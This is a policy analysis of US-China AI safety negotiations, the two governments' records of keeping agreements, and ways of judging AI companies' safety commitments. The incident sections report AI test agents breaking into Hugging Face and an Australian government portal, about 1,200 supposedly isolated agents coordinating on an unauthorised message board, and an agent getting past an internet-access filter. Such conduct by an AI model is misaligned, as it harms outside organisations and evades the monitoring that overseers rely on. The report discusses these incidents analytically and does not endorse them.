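The best argument for Scott Bessent and He Lifeng is that both presidents already send them to talk to each other. Bessent has a mandate from Trump, He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo, and each accepts the other as a counterpart. Their regular trade meetings also provided a scheduled time to discuss AI. A new pair of diplomats would have to earn the same standing and acceptance, and set up their own regular meetings.

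Bessent has also shown some influence over other departments. For months he pressed for tighter rules on China's access to American chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others preferred a softer approach. The Commerce Department issued such a rule on 16 November, just before Trump left for Asia. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) described Bessent as an "enforcer" who takes a tougher line with Xi than the president does. The survey experiments on hawks suggest that a reputation for toughness could help him defend a safety agreement at home.

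It could also make his safety proposals look to Beijing like part of a plan to hold China back. In the CNBC interview in which he announced the military understanding, he also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American companies must stay ahead. Someone in Beijing could easily conclude that an incident channel is meant to collect information about Chinese weaknesses.

Trade negotiators can normally offer a concession on one subject in return for something on another. Bessent has little room to do this, because US officials say chip controls are not negotiable, and chips are probably what China wants most. But a trade dispute can still interrupt the AI talks. In September the two countries extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months, so AI officials could be trying to set up their channel in January while their superiors argue about tariffs.

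Treasury also has a small staff for this work and little experience with AI. Diplomats have more practice at writing agreements, and the State Department's arms control bureau could handle the military understanding, but they would be less useful on the testing of commercial models. China's foreign ministry has neither the rank nor the technical knowledge to direct the agencies that regulate AI, so an American diplomat who dealt only with that ministry could negotiate a well-drafted agreement that the rest of the Chinese government did not feel obliged to follow.

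Technical staff could define an incident properly but could not decide what to tell a foreign government, so an emergency would require both them and officials with that authority. OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington or Beijing would show that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

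Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company's network. On the American side, engineers would have to work out from the logs what the agents did, a security official would have to decide how much of that to share with Beijing, and someone with authority would have to send the message. The recipient in China would have to understand the explanation and persuade the security ministries that it is true. Bessent could telephone He Lifeng, but neither man could answer technical questions about the break-in.

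It would therefore make sense to leave Bessent and He Lifeng in charge and set up a permanent working group under them, with named people from CAISI, a few Chinese testing institutes and both sides' security agencies. Diplomats and military officers could take over the Shenzhen understanding and try to get it in writing. The technical staff still could not commit their governments, and He Lifeng would still have to win over officials he does not command. But career officials who know each other would have a better chance than Bessent's telephone contacts of surviving the next change of administration. The last change ended the Geneva channel within a year of its opening.

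## How have the United States and China kept their earlier agreements?

No treaty obliged either government to keep the 2024 Geneva channel open, so letting it lapse was not a violation. A state *violates* an agreement when it fails to do something the agreement still requires. It *withdraws* lawfully when it leaves in the way the agreement allows, usually after a period of notice. Suppose Belland may leave an inspection treaty with Arvia on six months' notice. After giving notice, Belland withdraws lawfully if it admits Arvia's inspectors until the six months end, but it violates the treaty if it turns them away sooner.

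Arvia loses its inspections either way. A withdrawal is weak evidence that a government is dishonest, but it can be good evidence of how long its promises last.

The American and Chinese records are easier to compare if we ask what the state promised, whether the promise was binding, whether anyone could check it, what happened, and whether the other side accepts that account. The cases below are a handful out of thousands of agreements. Most are well known because somebody complained about them, so we can't use them to calculate how often either state keeps its word.

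### Cyber theft, 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The understanding was not legally binding and provided for no inspections. It also did not cover ordinary espionage. Chinese hackers who copied the design of an American jet engine would have broken the promise only if they meant to help a manufacturer, which would be hard to prove because China's air force might have wanted the design too.

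The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces then, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking that May. Another company, CrowdStrike, said it had seen attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. The hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would reduce the number of break-ins detected.

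In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, but that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. A month later US prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

Theft probably fell for two or three years and then rose again. It is unknown how much of the fall the agreement caused. American companies and officials supplied nearly all the evidence, and by 2018 the trade war had given Washington a reason to publicise violations.

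### The Phase One purchases, 2020–2021

China's promise to buy more American goods was much easier to check, because both countries publish trade statistics. In the binding Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels. The US Trade Representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the total commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion. By that count, China bought about 59% of what it had promised.

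The economist Chad Bown told Semafor in May 2026 that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised to buy. His claim is consistent with China's total purchases of about $318 billion. The target was $535 billion, so without the extra $200 billion China would have bought roughly $335 billion.

American exports covered by the deal fell more than 40% short of the target in 2020, and a Peterson Institute report described by Fortune (2021) attributed only part of that gap to the pandemic. The shortfall over the full two years was about 41%, so China does not seem to have caught up in 2021, although the two figures come from different counts. Bown thought the targets were "completely unrealistic" from the start. If he is right, the shortfall is evidence that China will agree to targets it cannot meet and that the United States will ask for them.

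China rejects this account. The State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claims that China scrupulously honoured the deal while the United States repeatedly violated it by tightening export controls and sanctions. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Outlines Positions on US Tariffs Export Controls in White Paper* (2025), the white paper also argued that China could have withdrawn by citing the pandemic as *force majeure* (an event beyond its control), and that staying in showed its "sincerity". But China still missed the deal's main target. If it had lawfully withdrawn, it would have a better record of compliance but a worse record of staying in agreements.

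China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, later said that American controls had violated the "spirit" of Phase One, a weaker charge than breaking a clause. It also said that China had met its commitments on intellectual property, farm trade and financial services on time, but USTR alleges that China fell short in all three.

No outsider has judged between the two countries. The agreement sends disputes to their own officials rather than to an independent panel. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) pointed out that the notice opening the US investigation in October 2025 did not mention this procedure.

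### Minerals, chips and tariffs under the 2025 truce

US and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025, after tariffs between their countries had passed 100%. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China was to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. On 4 April, China had begun requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. The resulting shortage forced some carmakers to cut or halt production, according to an International Energy Agency report quoted in The Tribune's *US presses China on Rare Earths ahead of Xis planned meeting* (2026).

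Washington expected the truce to end the shortage. But China had applied the licensing rule to every country, so it could deny that the rule was a countermeasure against the United States.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world broke American export law. It later softened the wording, but Beijing still called the guidance a serious violation of the Geneva consensus, according to IstoÉ's *China diz que posição dos EUA sobre Huawei vai contra conversas*. The American promises in the joint statement concerned tariffs, not export controls, so each government was accusing the other of breaking a term the text did not clearly contain.

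Trump and Xi agreed a broader truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. It capped Trump's second-term tariffs at about 20%, and China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year for three years, ease the supply of minerals and pause some export controls. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said China was meeting its soybean commitment, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). Greer had strong reason to complain about China, so his statement is good evidence that it was keeping this promise.

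Greer was much less satisfied with rare earths. In May, Scott Bessent had called China's performance on critical minerals "satisfactory, but not excellent", according to The Straits Times' *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce* (2026). By November, Greer said any extension of the truce beyond 10 January would depend largely on the "volume and pace" of shipments. He said September's extension lasted two months, rather than the six agreed earlier, because of doubts about compliance. The White House's published summary of the Busan deal listed a commitment to export licences but gave no tonnage, so outsiders cannot tell how far short China has fallen.

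Beijing objects mainly to the American rules of 16 November 2026, which restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rules run counter to understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Greer answered that the rules closed loopholes in an existing policy and applied to 20 to 25 countries.

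It is hard to judge who is right because the bargain seems to be unwritten. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes it as a "tacit understanding" that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while mineral supplies continued.

China did not immediately retaliate by cutting off minerals. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended until 27 January its pause on a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Two weeks earlier, both governments had extended other suspensions, including China's on port fees and America's on export controls for affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). Both sides have thus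 kept parts of the truce while accusing each other of breaking it.

The next dispute may be clearer. On 25 November Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that the rate could double, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). Greer said this fell within what China had accepted. A 20% tariff seems to fit the Busan cap as The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) describes it, but a 40% tariff would not.

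### Two American exits

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits when Trump pulled the United States out in May 2018. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire, that it ignored Iran's missiles, and that Iran had lied about its past work on weapons. The United States reimposed its sanctions that year, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019.

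Iran called the American exit a violation. The State Department had told Congress in 2015 that the deal was only a set of political commitments, not a treaty or a signed document. But the deal had a complaints procedure, which Trump did not use, and the UN Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution. Lawyers still disagree about whether that resolution obliged the United States to stay. This makes the exit harder to classify than an ordinary withdrawal, but the United States did stop providing the promised sanctions relief while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments.

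In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Much of the American negotiators' domestic constituency, which Putnam calls Level II, opposed the agreement.

The United States' two departures from the Paris climate agreement were lawful, though other governments could call them irresponsible. A party can give notice once the agreement has been in force for three years, and the exit takes effect a year later. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later. Under the agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and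 is not legally bound to achieve it.

### What each has largely kept

China's best record is on disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where panels of independent experts rule on complaints between members. In *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, Zhou counted 27 completed cases against China by October 2021. China settled 15 and implemented rulings in the other 12. He found only one major failure, over restrictions on importing films, and China compensated for it by giving American films more access to its market.

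Some of these rulings required China to give up policies it valued. For example, it ended its state monopoly on importing books and recordings, and it removed export duties and quotas on rare earths that it had defended as conservation measures. Other rulings supported reforms the government already wanted.

China also lost little by complying late, since the WTO does not normally make a member compensate for harm done before a ruling takes effect. In one case, China's duties on American chicken lasted from 2010 until 2018. After the rare-earth ruling, China abolished particular duties and quotas but kept its power to control exports, and in 2025 it used export licences for the same metals as leverage.

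The New START treaty with Russia is a good example of the United States keeping an agreement. The treaty, which the Senate approved in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared 1,350 warheads. The country stayed within the limits under three presidents from both parties.

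Russia did not fully accept that account, complaining that it could not confirm that the Americans had made some converted bombers and submarine launch tubes permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States withheld data in response. The evidence of American compliance is therefore much stronger for the first nine years than for the last few before the treaty expired in February 2026.

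### Does China comply better with precise or binding rules?

The WTO cases seem to show that China obeys rules that are both precise and binding. Zhou calls China's record impressive and better than those of other major members, but he describes its method as narrow because China changes little beyond what a panel has condemned. Webster (2013), in *Paper Compliance*, takes a harsher view of similar evidence. He agrees that China has a strong formal record, but argues that changing a law does not guarantee a change in practice. In an earlier article, *Fifteen Years On*, Zhou called China's implementation timely and satisfactory, but warned that poor transparency and new protectionist measures made it less significant.

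Simon Lester of the Cato Institute distinguishes between whether China obeys WTO rulings against it and whether it meets its WTO obligations in general, which critics often confuse. He thinks China does reasonably well at obeying rulings, and in a passage quoted by Econlib (2019) he adds that the United States and the European Union have ignored several. A government can obey every ruling against it and still break its obligations if its rivals never bring a case, or if it replaces each condemned measure with a new one.

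Whether a state complies with a rule may depend more on the rule's subject than on its wording. In 2016 an international tribunal issued a precise, binding ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared it void. Thirty years earlier, the United States had rejected a World Court judgment over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Williams (2020), in *International Law with Chinese Characteristics*, argues that China, like other powerful states, may refuse to comply when that suits its interests, but that international law still matters to it as a tool and a source of legitimacy.

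China also chooses its commitments carefully. According to IEU Monitoring (2025), it has ratified many binding agreements but has been wary of binding itself on national security and sovereignty. Its good record on tariffs and subsidies is therefore a poor guide to how it would keep an agreement on military AI, where it has made fewer promises and cares more about its freedom to act.

### What the pattern means for an AI agreement

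| State and promise | Binding? | Who could check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: no commercial cyber theft | No | Nobody independent | Theft fell, then probably recovered |
| China: Phase One purchases | Yes | Anyone with trade data | About 59% bought |
| China: soybeans under the truce | Unclear | Anyone with trade data | On track, says Greer |
| China: minerals under the truce | Unclear | Mainly the two governments | Disputed |
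| China: WTO rulings | Yes | WTO panels | Nearly all implemented |
| US: Iran nuclear deal | Disputed | Iran, from the sanctions in force | Left in 2018 |
| US: Paris agreement | Partly | Expert reviewers | Left lawfully twice |
| US: New START | Yes | Russian inspectors | Stayed within the limits |

The two best results came from agreements with precise, binding terms and outside checks. Eight chosen cases cannot show that these features caused the compliance, and Phase One, which was not one of the two, also had precise, binding targets.

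Changes of government are the main weakness on the American side. The United States left the Iran deal, left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined it once, and each of these decisions followed a change of party in the White House. An AI agreement that rests on Trump's word could likewise be abandoned after he leaves office in January 2029. Senate approval would help, but it requires a two-thirds vote and does not prevent withdrawal. In 2019 the United States left a Senate-approved treaty banning medium-range missiles, giving the required six months' notice and citing Russian violations.

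Xi has led China since before the 2015 cyber understanding, so a change of leader cannot explain China's failures since then. Those failures also do not show what a successor would do, and the alliance studies by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel are a reason not to assume that a successor would keep Xi's promises.

Vague terms cause disputes even when the same leaders stay in office. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is unwritten, and a promise to report serious AI incidents "promptly" would invite the same dispute as the pace of rare-earth shipments did. A promise to report within 72 hours any case in which an AI system breaks into a foreign network would be easier to judge. But the WTO cases suggest that the reporting government might read the definition as narrowly as it could and not report a system that was stopped just before it got in.

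The quarrel over chips shows the risk of one side thinking an agreement includes a term when the other does not. If Beijing regards restraint on chip controls as part of the bargain, it may treat the next Commerce Department rule as permission to stop sending incident reports. The negotiators could reduce this risk by writing down whether new chip controls would release China from its promises.

A promise not to train a particular kind of model in secret would resemble the cyber understanding more than the soybean purchases, because the other side would have to infer a breach from intelligence it might not want to reveal. Better checks would help establish whether a breach occurred, but they cannot keep a government in an agreement, as Iran found out. They also have to lead to a timely response. Trade figures had exposed the Phase One shortfall by early 2022, but the United States did not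 open its investigation until October 2025. A country can still buy soybeans four years late, but a model trained in breach of an agreement would have been finished, and perhaps copied, long before then.

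## How can an AI company's record be judged?

Anyone with trade data could see that China had missed its Phase One targets. No comparable figures show whether an AI company tests its models properly or guards them against theft, so outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish. Most of its promises are also voluntary, and it can usually rewrite them without outside approval.

Outsiders can still check several things:

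- Did the company do what it promised by the date it gave?
- Has it published a safety framework (its own rules for testing and restricting its most capable models), and does it follow those rules?
- When something goes wrong, how soon does it tell the people affected, the authorities and the public?
- What happens to employees who raise concerns?
- Have courts or regulators found that it broke the law?

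It makes sense to assess each kind of conduct separately, because a judgment against a company for harming its users is little evidence of whether it will publish test results on time.

### A promise that can fail and one that hardly can

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to find them at least as well as all the outsiders in its "bug bounty" programme, which pays people to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on 6 October. Anthropic graded its own work, but the goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, so Anthropic could have failed to meet it.

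A promise to "protect children", which companies made to the White House in 2023 as part of their voluntary commitments on AI, is hard to fail because so many actions could count as keeping it. A company could claim to keep it by blocking sexual images of minors, limiting how young children use its chatbot, or giving money to a charity. Researchers who later scored the commitments decided to credit any constructive step. They gave Meta the point for working with two organisations that fight child exploitation, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such exploitation. A promise to publish, by 1 March, how often a model refused 1,000 test requests for sexual images of minors would have been easier to score.

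### The White House commitments

That scoring comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had taken the action in question. The only funding acknowledged in the paper is a Stanford fellowship held by one of the researchers.

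The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
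| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting them. The average differs within the paper because Palantir has all three security measures in the detailed table but none in the text.

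The top score includes companies that make no audio or images but received full credit for marking them. The eight companies that do make them averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

A score of 53% may understate how well the companies kept their promises. They had promised to report publicly on their models, but not to publish proof that they had kept their other commitments, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed on about 76% of them, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

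Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, but Wang and colleagues rejected parts of these accounts. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing facts about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems.

### The Seoul commitments

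At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments.

It is easy to check whether a framework exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November 2025 that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one. Some of the others probably published late. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them during 2025.

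It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, and many commitments were so vague that the researchers could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

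### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

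Anthropic came first in the index with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. One passage gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade.

The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it assets worth about $665 million in 2021. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015, but xAI still received an F. The institute's views affect the scoring a little. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

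Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral lets anyone download and modify its models, so a rule about controlling access to them may well be a poor fit. That doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

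The overall grades combine areas that a negotiator would want to judge separately. Z.ai, for example, got an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, which covers benchmark results, lawsuits and military work, among other things. Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. The safety-framework grades draw on SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so they do not independently confirm SaferAI's findings.

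The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, which is its most important finding for anyone negotiating with them. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

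### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready, the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

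Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, along with safety goals that the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise it had encouraged others to rely on. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that when he asked about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said they contrasted that promise with the policy, which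 they called an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
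- Governments had acted slowly and were putting competitiveness and growth first.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. An employee writing in a personal capacity argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Effective Altruism Forum copy) that the policy had always allowed revision, including when other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

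This looks more like a lawful withdrawal from a treaty than a violation. Anthropic changed the rule openly, under a procedure the policy allowed, and said it was doing so before it reached the higher levels. But if the commenter's account is accurate, some employees described the promise as firmer than it was, and the right to revise it does not excuse that. Anthropic's first reason also supports caution as much as flexibility, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous cannot be confident that continuing is safe.

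Anthropic has since made several changes. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), a revision in April clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Anthropic cannot break this provision, because it allows a pause without promising one. Another revision that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

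Anthropic slowed down on 30 November, a decision its chief executive set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects and that no incident prompted the delay.

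The delay is better evidence of restraint than another policy document would be. Six weeks matters when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Amodei called the delays costly. But the cost is hard to judge from outside. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, jumped on the news. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. It chose the delay itself, so the episode cannot show whether it would have honoured the old pledge when a pause was inconvenient.

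### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and then moved to contain them.

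METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The charge against OpenAI is that it lost control of a dangerous test and did not realise it until a week after the attack ended. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

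In OpenAI's favour, it published a technical report, and outsiders from METR and Redwood Research published theirs on the same day. It also paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Those measures did not fully work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models.

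To judge fairly how a company handled such an incident, we need to know when it happened, when the company realised, and when it told the victim. Taking a long time to realise is a failure of monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, the company realised nine days after the attack began. Waiting a long time to tell the victim after that is a failure of disclosure, and is much stronger evidence than slow detection that the company will hide problems from a negotiating partner.

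The same test applies to the Australian government data portal that OpenAI's agents hacked into. Any delay in telling Australia before OpenAI's staff knew about the break-in counts against the company's monitoring, and any delay after that counts against its openness. A company can reasonably say it needed time to establish the facts, but it could still have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later.

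Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The oldest breach stayed out of public view longer than the one at Hugging Face. How badly that reflects on Anthropic depends on when its staff found out. The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in early June, so neither company's grade reflects these disclosures.

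### Google, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

The table covers the same questions for four other developers, using the evidence in the index. The White House scores come from Wang and colleagues.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House score | 77% (Google) | 67% | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Published a safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main weakness in its safety rules | Dropped its pause pledge | Weakened its pause pledge | Nobody clearly in charge of decisions | Mostly defers to the state |
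| Treatment of staff who raise concerns | Complaints of retaliation | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement | No published policy | No published policy, no known retaliation |
| Harm or legal trouble | Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots | $375 million jury finding on child safety | Reported sexual images of minors | US claims of military ties, which it denies |
| Answered the survey? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
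| Overall grade | C | D+ | F | D- |

The row on harm mixes different kinds of evidence. A jury has ruled against Meta, while the lawsuits against Google contain allegations that a court may reject. The claims about Z.ai come from the US government, which is competing with China. A careful negotiator would give the jury's finding the most weight and check whether an appeal had changed it.

Google DeepMind's biggest problem as a counterpart may be unclear control over releases. Its framework is fairly detailed, but the reviewers could not tell which company body could halt a release over its executives' objections. They also saw a gap between its leader's safety message and Google's lobbying on regulation. Opposing a bill is legal, but it is useful evidence of which promises a company would resist.

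The reviewers thought Meta's policy for whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing) was reasonable in itself, but that the company's treatment of critics undermined it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published such policies in full. The reviewers also questioned OpenAI's treatment of staff, citing the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister. Employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders about a breach, so a company that punishes them makes its other promises harder to check.

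Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but had not published a framework two years later. It has some defence, because China has binding registration and security rules for AI services, with penalties of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The Future of Life Institute suggests that these rules partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary promises. But it also notes that no binding national rule in China yet explicitly addresses the most extreme risks, which the Seoul frameworks were meant to cover.

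### Companies that disclose more can look worse

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with its scaling policy and reported four shortfalls. In one, it had finished a set of tests three days late. Counting reported breaches would make Anthropic look worse than a company that had never checked its own compliance.

Suppose two companies each have 50 serious incidents in a year. The first reports 40 of them and the second reports five, so the more open company appears eight times as dangerous. Inspectors then examine a random sample of records at each company and find 20 incidents at each. The first company had already reported 16 of its 20, or 80%, which suggests that its 40 reports represent about 50 incidents. The second had reported two of its 20, or 10%, so its five reports also represent about 50. This method works only if inspectors can find hidden incidents as easily as reported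 ones, which is an optimistic assumption.

The indexes tend to have the opposite bias. They give credit for publishing, and a company that says nothing usually gets a zero or an F even if it has good safeguards. Anthropic is the only company in the AI Safety Index that publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave, which helps its grade. The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true. Negotiators may therefore be too generous to companies that write good documents if they rely on an index, though relying on news of incidents will make them too hard on open companies.

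### Companies that promise less break less

Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai had published a safety framework by June 2026. Only Z.ai broke a promise, because DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. A list of broken promises would therefore make DeepSeek look better, although the public knows no more about its safety rules than about Z.ai's. Democratic alliances may look reliable for a similar reason, if their leaders avoid promises they might not keep.

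A company can improve its record by loosening its rules. After Anthropic reported that its tests were three days late, it extended the interval between them from three months to six. It argued that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which may be true, but the change also meant it could meet every deadline while testing half as often.

Withdrawn promises distort a company's record the most. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps seven, breaks one and withdraws two before they come due. It has kept 70% of its promises, but leaving out the withdrawn ones raises its score to 88%. Anyone scoring AI companies should list withdrawals separately, with the date and the reason given, and note how demanding each promise was. That list would include the pause pledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped, even though none of the four may ever have technically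 broken one.

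## Who should represent the AI industry when its leaders' records are disputed?

On 29 September 2026, the four companies that had weakened or dropped their pause pledges made a new promise at the White House, alongside xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their leaders and President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

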